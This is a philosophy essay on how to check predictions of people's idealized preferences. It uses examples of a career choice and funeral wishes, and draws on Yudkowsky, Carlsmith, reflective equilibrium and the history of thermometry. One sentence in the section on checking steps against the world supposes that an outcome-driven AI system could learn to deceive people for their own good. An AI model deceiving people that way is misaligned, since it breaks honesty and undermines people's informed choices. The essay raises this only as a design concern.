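A simple internalist might say that farming can be good for Mara only if she would care about it under the right conditions. But some conditions would make her care about almost anything. If a drug made her adore sheep, that wouldn't be evidence about whether farming suits her. Rosati therefore adds a second tier. Something can be good for Mara only if she would care about it for her actual self under certain conditions, and the results of those conditions must matter to her when she considers them in "ordinary optimal conditions". Roughly,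 this means that Mara is awake, calm and rational, is not drugged or hypnotized, and isn't overlooking readily available information.

On an ordinary good day, Mara would not care what a drugged Mara wanted, so being drugged is the wrong condition for idealizing her preferences. She might also not care what Railton's A+, the version of her with complete knowledge, wanted for her, if that version seemed too unlike her. Complete knowledge would then be the wrong condition for Mara too, though it might be right for somebody else.

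This gives Mara much, but not all, of the control. Rosati decides that the ordinary optimal conditions include calm, and requiring calm is sometimes controversial, as with the dying patients whose distress may have been an insight. The two tiers are also only a requirement, so they can exclude some conditions and still leave several acceptable sets, under which Mara would give different verdicts.

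Hawkins thinks internalists should ask for less. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure or happiness from writing and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia, and Hawkins concludes that a good already in a person's life must engage her in some way. She does not require this of choices about the future. The best choice may be one that a person does not recognize as good at all, especially when it would require her to change. On this view, Mara could reject the farm under every condition she now trusts and still be wrong about it, because she might come to value farming once she was doing it.

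### Extrapolating people as they wish

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to everyone at once. He proposed that the goal of an AI system far more capable than people should be whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be, and had developed further together. "Coherent" refers to agreement among people's wishes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that such agreement would emerge, but a prediction about Mara alone doesn't need it.

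Yudkowsky adds that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants in the relevant sense. Deciding which desires Fred would want to count comes before working out what his desires support overall.

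Yudkowsky thinks that claiming to know Fred's deeper wishes does not by itself entitle someone to act on them. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and for how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks friends should usually act only on short-distance wishes, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision.

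Yudkowsky would let an AI system go further, but he trusts our distant future selves' warnings more than their recommendations. Suppose those selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

He also admits that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers must supply a first method of extrapolating people, which the system can then use to find out which method people would prefer. The programmers' choice may have lasting effects even if nobody keeps their method.

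### The matching test

Researchers could run a much smaller test with Mara. Before she hears any prediction, she writes down the conditions under which she would trust her own verdict. She might ask for a fortnight's holiday, an explanation of the accounts from someone outside the family, and a working week on the farm in November. The predictor receives her list and records a forecast, which the researchers keep from her. Mara then goes through the conditions and gives her verdict, and the predictor is right if the forecast matches it.

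If each person chooses the conditions for their own verdict, researchers would no longer have to decide for everybody whether reading or experience is the better guide. One person may ask for a good night's sleep and another for a month in a monastery. Researchers would probably have to exclude conditions they cannot provide, such as ten years of farming. With a hundred people, the score would be the number of predictions that match the person's verdict, although each person might have given a different verdict under someone else's conditions.

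If Mara writes her list in February, when she is exhausted, she may ask only to have the whole thing over by Friday. Rosati's second tier suggests that researchers could wait to ask her until she has slept and is thinking clearly. That puts a little of their own theory back into the test, but probably a part that Mara would accept.

To treat the score as evidence about idealized verdicts, researchers must assume that the conditions a person chooses in advance are the right ones. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised several objections to such assumptions.

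### When actual attitudes choose

People may disagree with themselves about how to decide. Mara may want to decide with her family present because the farm concerns them all, but also want to decide far away from them because she knows they will press her. Telling her to decide in whichever way she really prefers doesn't help. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. He also suspects the answer might depend on the weather or what the person had for breakfast.

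Researchers could investigate how common this is, for example by asking Mara for her list in March and again in April. If the lists differ in ways that would probably change her verdict, her own standards do not give the predictor a single target. For many people the two lists might well be similar, since few would object to sleep and correct accounts.

Carlsmith also asks why preferences about how to decide should have authority over a person's other preferences. Suppose someone wants a colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. The second desire doesn't obviously outrank the first just because it is about the first, though we naturally side with it. The problem is less severe in the matching test, because Mara's other concerns can still influence her verdict. But the conditions may already have weakened some of those concerns. If she chooses to decide in a quiet hotel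 by the sea, her attachment to the farm may hardly come to mind.

The objection I find hardest to answer on the test's own terms is that if a person's actual attitudes fix the conditions, that person cannot be mistaken about the conditions. This objection applies to everyone, not just Mara.

Carlsmith thinks people do treat their ways of deciding as open to criticism. If Mara noticed that she always chose whatever was least trouble when she stayed in a quiet hotel, she might reasonably conclude that the hotel was a bad place for her to make decisions. A man who trusts only his horoscope, and refuses to hear anything against it, seems to have chosen badly even if he is content with his choice. Rosati could reply that he is overlooking readily available information, but she would then be using her own standard to correct his.

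### When idealized attitudes choose

If the conditions are those that an idealized version of the man would choose, such as one who knew more, somebody still has to decide how to idealize him for that choice. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step. One can always ask why there are not a hundred copies, or why nobody checks the second ten.

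A natural way to stop this regress is to look for a *self-ratifying procedure*, which is a method of idealization that the resulting idealized person would endorse. Carlsmith objects that self-ratification is far too easy to achieve. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist knows that it would do the same to her. After reading it, she would think the book had opened her eyes, just as successful brainwashing could leave someone grateful for it.

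Suppose Mara could use any of four procedures. For each one, we know what she would conclude about the farm after going through it, and which procedure she would then choose.

| Procedure | What she would then choose | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: a month alone with the accounts | A | stay in research |
| B: a month of talks with her family | B | take the farm |
| C: a year of work on the farm | C | take the farm |
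| D: one evening's thought after work | A | stay in research |

If *f*(X) is the procedure Mara would choose after X, then *f*(A) = A, *f*(B) = B, *f*(C) = C and *f*(D) = A. A procedure is self-endorsing when *f*(X) = X. This excludes D, because after one tired evening (D) Mara would rather have had the month with the accounts (A). But A, B and C are all self-endorsing and give different answers about the farm, so we can't use self-endorsement to choose among them.

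Asking again does not help, since *f*(*f*(B)) is still B. The result of counting endorsements depends on which procedures are on the list. A has more endorsements than B because D also supports it, but if we add E, an evening with her brother after which Mara would choose B, then A and B have two each. The regress is the opposite case, in which no procedure endorses itself because a week's thought makes her want a month, a month makes her want a year, and so on without end.

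Yudkowsky anticipated that there might be several self-consistent endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He was willing to accept any of them as long as the result was a good place to live. That attitude is sensible, but it relies on an idea of a good place to live that does not come from the endpoints themselves.

### Small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Carlsmith that taking small steps might keep us from choosing a self-ratifying procedure blindly. The person must approve each step before taking it. Mara approves a holiday, the rested Mara approves a careful look at the accounts, and the better-informed Mara approves a week on the farm. Brainwashing would usually fail this test, because the approval has to come before the change.

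But approval at every step doesn't guarantee that the original person would approve of the end result. Suppose each step changes Mara's mind on three of a hundred questions about how to live, and she accepts changes on up to five questions per step. She will approve every step, but after twenty steps she may have changed her mind on sixty questions, which the original Mara would not have accepted.

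Giving the original Mara a veto over the result would prevent this, but it could also prevent her from learning anything surprising. Yudkowsky raises the same problem for humanity. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, including by some of the changes we now think were moral progress. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and accept or reject it, but he thinks neither using one nor doing without one is a trivial matter.

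Christiano thinks small steps are most useful for fixing the most obvious problems, and that hard questions about the best kind of idealization remain after that. He also warns that even simple steps involve values, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step can strengthen some against others. For example, if Mara talks to her brother before she reads the accounts, she may read them looking for a way to keep the farm.

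In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a related objection to Christiano's iterated amplification, a scheme in which people or trusted models check an AI system's training in stages. Human approval at each stage records what people endorsed but does not show that they should have endorsed it. Smaller stages limit how much can go wrong in each one but do not remove the problem. That limit could still be valuable for Mara, who may need only three or four steps.

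### Checking the steps against the world

Some steps can be judged by more than approval. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Bui (2026) point out that Yudkowsky's proposal presupposes accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Unlike an extrapolated wish, accuracy and competence can be checked today. Kazeev and Bui suggest testing the accuracy of AI systems with forecasting scores and calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events they call 80% likely happen. Kazeev and Bui propose judging competence by outcomes chosen in advance, such as whether a business plan produces a viable business.

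The earlier test of whether the accounts improve people's predictions about farm life could also compare Mara's procedures. If people who spent a month with the accounts got 24 of 30 predictions right on average, and people who spent it talking to their families got 12, that would be a reason to prefer A to B as a source of information, whether or not the families approved of family talks. So checking predictions against the facts can sometimes give a reason to choose between procedures that endorse themselves equally.

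It cannot always do so. If A and C led to equally good forecasts, Mara would still have one verdict for research and another for the farm. Kazeev and Bui acknowledge that judging advice by its outcome requires someone to decide which outcome counts. Advice about education, for instance, could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They choose the outcome according to the user's goal, and treat a dispute about that goal as a legitimate disagreement about values.

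They also notice that good outcomes and honesty can conflict. Inflated confidence in a treatment may help patients keep taking it, so a system that pursued only good outcomes might learn to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Bui rule this out by requiring the system to pursue its goal honestly. Many people would agree with them, but Mara could not use a forecasting score to decide whether to prefer an accurate picture of farming to a rosy one that would keep her going through the winter.

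Spizzirri's argument about preferences over preferences applies to what remains. If people's values conflict, asking how they would like to resolve the conflict elicits further values, which can conflict too. Spizzirri concludes that this regress either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. He is arguing against attempts to give AI systems a fixed statement of human values, but Mara's list has the same structure, since her preference for deciding alone is no more neutral than her preference for research.

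"Arbitrary" may be too strong, however. Mara can defend the accounts by naming the mistakes they would correct, even if she cannot prove that her conditions are the best possible. Carlsmith thinks that when she has no more reasons of this kind, she has to take responsibility for a choice that no idealized version of herself can make for her. Her list would then partly create the standard for her decision, and a predictor could predict her verdict correctly without having discovered a standard that existed before she chose it.

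### What choosing in advance achieves

Even if all these objections stand, choosing the conditions in advance prevents researchers from picking the ones that make their predictor look most accurate. In the earlier example of a hundred people, a day's reading and a year's experience produced different verdicts for 35 of them. A predictor that tossed a coin would match either set of verdicts for about 50 people. But if the researchers could decide afterwards which verdict to use for each person, they would find a match for all 35 people whose verdicts differed and for about half of the other 65, so the coin would seem to be right for about 67 people.

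If the person chooses the conditions in advance, a failed prediction is also harder to explain away. Had Mara said beforehand that her weekend with the accounts was enough, a defender of the predictor could not simply reply that she had never run a farm. The defender would have to argue that she was wrong about which conditions to trust. That argument may be right, but it is about Mara's own standards, and she can answer it.

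She should be able to revise her list, since people learn things they could not have anticipated. Researchers can ask for her reason and whether it would have mattered if the verdict had gone the other way. If the week in November turned out to be the wettest in forty years, she has a good reason to ask for another week, and anyone can check the rainfall. If she only dislikes the verdict, the prediction has still passed or failed the test she set. She can still ignore the verdict when she decides about the farm.

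## Reflective equilibrium as a reply

On a widely held view of justification, Mara can start with conditions that seem sensible, see what they imply about particular cases, and revise whatever fits worst. She doesn't have to prove first that the conditions on her list are the right ones.

The view goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1950s how anyone could justify rules of inference. We defend an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and we defend the rules by showing that they produce inferences we accept. We change a rule if it produces an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought the circle was virtuous because agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs.

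John Rawls proposed something similar for ethics. His 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* first defines competent judges as people of normal intelligence who know the facts, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. From their moral judgments Rawls selects the *considered judgments*, which a judge makes after careful inquiry, feeling certain and having nothing to gain or fear from the outcome. He then looks for principles that would produce the same judgments if someone applied them deliberately.

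Rawls took two precautions against circularity. He did not define competent judges by the principles they accept, because he wanted to argue that principles are reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow them. He also excluded any judgment that someone reached by consciously applying the principle under test. A hospital would ignore the first precaution if it counted patients as well informed only when they refused aggressive treatment, and then cited their refusals as evidence of what informed patients want.

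People can also use principles to correct their judgments. Rawls observes that people often blame someone for a trait the person could not have changed even by choosing to. When they notice that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they frequently keep the rule and withdraw the judgment.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the result of such mutual correction *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which principles and particular judgments fit together after each has changed in light of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which does little more than make a person's initial judgments consistent, from the wide version Rawls favoured, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Norman Daniels stressed the role of background theories, for example about psychology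 or the nature of persons. He required these theories to have some support independent of the judgments that already support the principles.

This suggests a reply to the circularity argument. Anyone who checks a prediction does rely on some claim about the idealizing conditions, as the critic says, but that claim can be provisional. Researchers can revise the conditions, the predicted verdicts and their own judgments about particular cases together, without first proving any of them.

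### Calm verdicts and a funeral

Suppose researchers want to validate a predictor of what bereaved people would want for a funeral. They have interviewed 100 widows and widowers about the choice between a brief cremation and a full service, and have noted each person's mood and what they expected each ceremony to be like. They begin by counting only the verdicts of people who were calm. There are 30 of these, and the predictor matches 24, or 80%.

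One of the other 70 is Ruth, who cried throughout the interview. She wants a long funeral service with the hymns her husband loved, and she knows what it will cost and who is likely to come. Most people would say her verdict counts. Her grief is a large part of the reason for holding a funeral, not a mistake about it. If she could wait until she was calm, she might choose something more convenient that meant less to her.

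The judgment about Ruth conflicts with the condition, so the researchers have to give up one of them. They could keep the condition and dismiss the judgment as sympathy. They could also make an exception for funerals, but without a reason why funerals are different, this would be the kind of patching Enoch complained about. They do better to ask why calm seemed important. Hunger seems to have misled Fisher and Rangel's bidders, and exhaustion may mislead Mara, by giving them a false picture of an option. The researchers therefore replace "calm" with "free of emotions that misrepresent the option" and go back to their notes.

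| Verdicts | Number | Matches with the predictor | Count if only calm verdicts do | Count under the revised condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, with an accurate picture | 25 | 21 | yes | yes |
| Calm because numb with shock, with an inaccurate picture | 5 | 3 | yes | no |
| Upset, with an accurate picture | 50 | 20 | no | yes |
| Upset, with an inaccurate picture | 20 | 9 | no | no |

The revision readmits Ruth and 49 others who were upset but understood both ceremonies. It still excludes people such as a man whose guilt has wrongly convinced him that the guests at a small funeral would think he had not loved his wife. It also removes five calm verdicts given by people so numb that they expected to feel as little at the funeral as they did in the interview.

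The predictor now matches only 41 of 75 verdicts, or about 55%. Its defender might argue that grief distorted the 50 readmitted verdicts. The method allows this, since the forecasts can also count as evidence. But Rawls advises anyone who overrules a considered judgment to look for a mistaken belief or a bias that explains the judgment. If most of the people who gave those 50 verdicts had badly underestimated the cost, the defender would have a case. Otherwise it is more reasonable to conclude that the predictor has learned what calm people want.

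Daniels's requirement also applies here, so the claim that these 50 people had an accurate picture needs support other than a wish to count their verdicts. As with Mara's predictions about farm life, the researchers could compare what people expected of the funeral with what happened.

### Cases kept in reserve

A critic may suspect that enough adjustment would make any theory fit. To guard against this, researchers can keep some cases out of the adjustment, then test the theory on them. Rawls suggested a test of this kind, in which principles should give acceptable answers in new and difficult cases. He compared this with a scientific theory's ability to predict unknown facts.

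The researchers could set aside a dozen cases before they revise the condition, then ask people who know nothing about the revision whether the verdict in each case should count. Philosophers may not be the best people to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Baderin's argument that the public's judgments about cases depend less on principles than philosophers' do. It also cites a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers, even on topics they knew well. The researchers should therefore vary the order, as Sobel's ice-cream testers did.

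Suppose one of the reserved cases is the squash player who wants to hit his opponent with the racket. He may be angry and still accurately picture the blow, the injury and his expulsion from the club. The revised condition would then count his verdict, but nearly everyone the researchers ask says it should not. The researchers chose the condition with Ruth in mind. They did not expect this result and probably do not want it.

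The researchers could revise the theory again to require that an emotion not hide the person's other concerns either. This excludes the squash player, who normally cares about his opponent but cannot feel that concern at that moment. It may also exclude a widow who spends her children's savings on the funeral, so the researchers would have to recheck the 50 readmitted verdicts. They would also need new cases for the next test, because the squash player's case has now helped to shape the theory.

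A failure of this kind shows that the theory does not fit people's judgments, but those judgments could be wrong, perhaps because the people who made them distrust anger. Even so, a condition that keeps fitting new cases deserves more confidence than one that fits only the cases used to build it.

### Thermometers without a trusted scale

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature, which the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in his book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the measurements. Makers could mark every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the instruments disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which was right, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands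 as it warms, but to measure that, they needed a thermometer they could already trust.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, 33.7 on the alcohol one and 19.2 on the water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best choice. But his calculation assumed that it always takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree. This was false on John Dalton's theory of heat, so Dalton had no reason to accept the result. Similarly, when researchers defend a validation proxy by appealing to one idealization theory, people who reject that theory have little reason to accept the defense.

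Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, published a test in 1847 that assumed less. He checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5. Regnault also compared two air thermometers that contained air at different densities. Up to about 340 °C, they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees.

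Regnault had not shown that air thermometers gave the true temperature, but he had a good reason to stop relying on mercury at high temperatures. He still used mercury thermometers when building his air thermometers, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. This was acceptable because the tubes held little air and the two types of thermometer agreed well at lower temperatures. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that scientists begin with an inherited standard, without regarding it as certain, and use it to correct or extend the system it belongs to. For example, Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming without proof that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes.

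The researchers in the funeral case work similarly when they start with calm verdicts and then find out where calm misleads. They could also use Regnault's test. If a week's reflection is a good condition, the verdict should not depend much on whether the week starts on Monday or Thursday, or on which of two equally accurate leaflets people read. If such details often change the verdict, "a week's reflection" does not name a single standard, just as "a mercury thermometer" did not.

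The comparison has limits. Regnault's test relies on the principle that a thing has only one temperature at a time, which is why disagreement between two thermometers shows a fault. It is less clear that Mara has only one idealized verdict about the farm. Two types of instrument could also each pass the test and still disagree. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a gaseous sulphur compound differed from an air thermometer by 2.95 degrees at around 320 °C. If thermometers using the same gas had always agreed perfectly, he could not have used his test to choose between the two gases.

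Physics eventually provided further support for the choice of temperature scale. A theory of gases linked their behaviour to absolute temperature, and experiments by James Joule and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) helped connect absolute temperature to the readings of gas thermometers. The laws that use absolute temperature also predict many other things, such as the pressure of a heated gas, so a badly chosen scale would have caused problems elsewhere in physics.

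Idealized verdicts do not support laws like these. Even if verdicts that meet the revised condition predicted who is content with the funeral a year later, that contentment would be only another verdict, as Mara's regret would be. Gases would have seemed to behave oddly if physicists had chosen the wrong thermometer, but it isn't clear that anything comparable would go wrong if researchers chose the wrong idealizing conditions.

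### Calm people judging whether calm matters

Critics can object that reflective equilibrium brings in an idealization theory at the first step, the selection of considered judgments. In 1971 Rawls wanted these judgments to come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes considered judgments as made "under idealized circumstances and without errors".

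This would be a serious problem in the funeral case. Suppose Ruth protests that her grief helps her see what matters about the funeral. Researchers who followed Rawls strictly would have to ignore her protest because she is upset. Only calm people would help decide whether only calm verdicts count, so the condition could easily go unchallenged.

Rawls had an answer to the charge that such conditions are arbitrary. In 1951 he defended the qualities of a competent judge as ones that generally help people come to know things, and he excluded fear and partiality because they are recognized obstacles to justice. This defense works well for someone settling a dispute between strangers, but it does much less to show that grief prevents a widow from knowing what she wants for her husband's funeral.

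A better reply is to stop filtering judgments in advance. David Lewis held that intuitions and philosophical theories are all opinions, and that a reasonable aim is to bring them into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also denies that we need to preselect considered judgments. Joseph Raz made a related point about Rawls's preference for confident judgments. We may well give up a hesitant judgment during reflection because it conflicts with others, but hesitation is no reason to leave it out from the start.

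If researchers accept this, Ruth's protest counts as a judgment that their theory has to fit or explain away. They also have to let in many bad judgments, including the opinion of the man who thinks he has a glass of gin. Mistakes as clear as his should be easy to remove once reflection begins. The researchers still start from unproved opinions, as one would expect from the problem of the criterion, but they can revise any condition.

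### Coherence without credibility

Richard Brandt, who wanted to test desires by cognitive psychotherapy, thought that reflective equilibrium starts from normative beliefs that deserve no trust. People hold these beliefs with varying strength, and he saw no reason to think that the stronger ones are more credible. If none of the initial beliefs is credible, making them fit together may only produce a consistent fiction.

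One reply is that Brandt overlooks how much happens between the first judgments and the last. T. M. Scanlon emphasizes that people learn more about their judgments, and may modify them, as they look for principles to explain them. Someone who has compared many cases and heard the arguments against their view usually has a more credible view than someone who has done neither. Catherine Elgin replies instead that some commitments need to be tenable at the outset, for reasons other than their fit with the rest, so that coherence has something to build on. Baumberger and Brun similarly argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

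The funeral case has some independent support of this kind, because the researchers can check whether people's expectations of the ceremony were accurate. But they cannot check in this way whether accurate expectations make a verdict authoritative, and Brandt's objection remains strong on that point. The objection also applies to his own proposal, since someone has to accept that the desires that survive his psychotherapy are the ones that count.

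Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath press a related objection with the more extreme case of someone who sincerely judges that people are morally required to kill at random. If this person is calm, informed and confident, the judgment counts as considered on the usual definition. They could then adjust their other beliefs to fit it and reach equilibrium with an appalling view. In the same way, the man who trusts only his horoscope might conclude that a verdict counts only if he gives it under a favourable sign, and adjust his other beliefs to fit that.

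One response to Kelly and McGrath's case is to exclude unjustified judgments at the start. Defenders of the method mostly reject this because reflection is partly meant to determine which judgments are unjustified. Carl Knight instead compares the would-be killer with a scientist so committed to creationism that apparently proper scientific procedure leads to absurd results, which we do not usually blame on the procedure. Scanlon goes further and denies that an informed and conscientious search for equilibrium is always enough to justify the person who carried it out.

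Scanlon's answer is plausible, but he concedes that people can be in equilibrium without being justified. If so, researchers cannot defend a validation proxy merely by reporting that their own judgments have settled. They would have to show which challenges their judgments have withstood, such as the reserved cases and Ruth's protest.

### Which equilibrium

Joe Carlsmith asks which process of reaching equilibrium people should use. They might give great weight to simple principles and abandon many intuitions, or do the reverse. In a science with known answers, we could choose whichever balance leads to the right answer most often, but Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why that balance should carry over to questions of value, where no independent answers exist. In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015), McPherson similarly complains that reflective equilibrium gives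 no informative way to settle central disputes about method.

Scanlon largely accepts that the method is empty in this sense, since it allows every kind of argument to be considered. But he points out that it excludes some views, such as the view that one class of judgments is justified before the process begins. Researchers using the method therefore could not treat the verdicts people reach when calm as authoritative from the start, though the method would not determine how much weight to give simplicity.

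A formal model makes this choice explicit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a person's commitments as a set of sentences and a theory as a smaller set of principles that imply others. They score each combination on three qualities. *Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the current commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how far the current commitments respect the initial ones. The total score is

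*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The simulated person chooses the theory that scores best with their current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This always comes to an end because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

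An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A complicated theory that preserves all of someone's initial judgments scores 1 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 1 for faithfulness. A simple theory that requires them to abandon several judgments scores 1, 0.8 and 0.6. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their main examples (0.35, 0.55 and 0.10), the complicated theory scores 0.56 overall and the simple one 0.85. If we swap the weights for systematicity and faithfulness, the complicated theory scores higher, with 0.92 to the simple one's 0.76. Beisbart and colleagues suggest several ways to set the weights, including leaving them to the person who is reflecting, but do not choose between them.

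Even with fixed weights, one starting point can lead to two different results. In one of the model's examples, a person starts with five commitments, and two simple theories each explain three of them but contradict one of the others. The commitments have no content in the example, but we can imagine that the person thinks both the dementia patient's earlier refusal and her present contentment should count. On one theory, only the earlier self's verdict counts, and on the other, only the later self's does. The theories are equally good by the model's standards, so the simulated person ends up with one of them at random and gives up the commitment it contradicts.

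Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95% of these runs, the person reached a combination with the highest possible score. In 75% of those successful runs, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium state. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. The process is therefore fairly good at finding the best combination for a given starting point and set of weights, but different starting points can have different best combinations.

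Later simulations with the same model tested how often different starting points lead to the same equilibrium. They covered 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and about 77% of those led to only one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of them, or about 27%.

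People who end up with different views may still agree more than they did before. In the simulations, 7% of the paired sets of initial commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, compared with 31% of the paired results. Putting more weight on systematicity increased this share. So some of the agreement comes from a shared preference for simple theories, which is the kind of preference Carlsmith wants someone to justify.

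Another set of simulations started from every possible set of commitments about a few sentences, for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only about 22 equilibria. This reduction counts against the charge that reflective equilibrium lets people keep whatever they started with. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses another model and finds it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each member is certain to reach one.

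Real researchers can talk to each other, unlike the people in the first model. Scanlon recommends that people who reach different equilibria go back to where they diverged and ask whether either of them would now choose differently. One team studying funerals may have kept the judgment about Ruth, while another dismissed it as sympathy and counted only calm verdicts. If they discuss the difference, the second team may decide that it dismissed the judgment too quickly. If both teams still stand by their choices, Scanlon would allow that two conflicting views can be equally justified. The predictor would then score 80% by one team's standard and 55% by the other's.

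## Agreement among several proxies as evidence

The two teams studying funerals disagree about which verdicts to count, but some people may give the same verdict under every condition. Suppose a widow asks for a full service while she is crying, and again a month later when she is calm. Her sister, who has known her for fifty years, says unprompted that she would want this. A critic can object to each verdict, because grief may have distorted the widow's first answer, calm may have dulled her feelings by the second, and her sister may be projecting her own wishes. But three such different faults are unlikely to produce the same answer.

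Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another, whereas this reply to the circularity argument compares proxies of different types. It doesn't require any one proxy to be correct.

### Why agreement counts

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. For example, we trust that a table is there partly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could deceive both senses in the same way. To test for robustness, researchers apply various independent methods, identify what stays the same, work out what the agreement depends on, and try to explain the cases where it breaks down.

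Wimsatt prefers several weak, independent arguments to one long chain of reasoning. If each step in a five-step chain has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the probability that all five are sound is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But if three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the probability that they all fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The defence of a single proxy often looks like a chain. For example, patients' verdicts after a hospital gives them a week to think are good evidence only if they use the week to think, if thinking corrects their mistakes, and if the corrected verdicts are the ones that matter.

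The psychologist Donald Campbell, whose work Wimsatt builds on, thought that people who validate psychological tests usually have only other imperfect measures to compare them with. As Campbell put it, "we have no 'criterion' to check them against". Anyone who predicts idealized verdicts is in the same position. Campbell advised measuring each thing in two or more ways that share as few irrelevant features as possible.

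### Three proxies that agree

Suppose that, before consulting any proxy, researchers think Mara's idealized verdict is as likely to favour the farm as research. They then use three proxies, each of which is right 70% of the time whichever answer is correct, and all three favour research. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Since the proxies agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so the probability that they are right is 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7), or about 93%.

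But if each proxy involves an interviewer who plainly admires scientists, this one bias could determine all three answers. The proxies would then always agree and be right 70% of the time, so the second and third would add nothing to the first. If the bias determines the answers only half the time, and the errors are otherwise independent, the probability that the proxies are right when all three agree is about 76%.

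| How the errors arise | All three right | All three wrong | Probability of being right if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| One bias always fixes all three answers | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| The bias operates half the time | 52.2% | 16.4% | 76% |

The last figure is closer to 70% than to 93% because the bias makes agreement more common. The three proxies always agree when the bias operates but only 37% of the time when it doesn't, so about 73% of unanimous answers come from cases where it operates.

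Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to disagree. Suppose Mara chooses among ten equally likely arrangements, such as leasing out the fields or running the farm with her brother. Suppose also that each proxy is right 70% of the time, and that the proxies' errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If three proxies agree, they are then about 99.9% likely to be right. It may therefore be worth asking people for more than a yes or no. Having more options doesn't help if one bias determines all the answers, because the probability is then still 70%.

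All of these figures assume that each proxy is right 70% of the time, but a proxy's accuracy depends on what it is used to predict. The three proxies might be right 70% of the time about what people would want with full information, but only 40% of the time about what they would want after living with the choice. On the second question, all three would be right with a probability of 6.4% and wrong with a probability of 21.6%, so a unanimous answer would be right only about 23% of the time. Agreement on an option would then be good evidence that people would want it with full information, but evidence against their wanting it after living with the choice.

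### How different the methods must be

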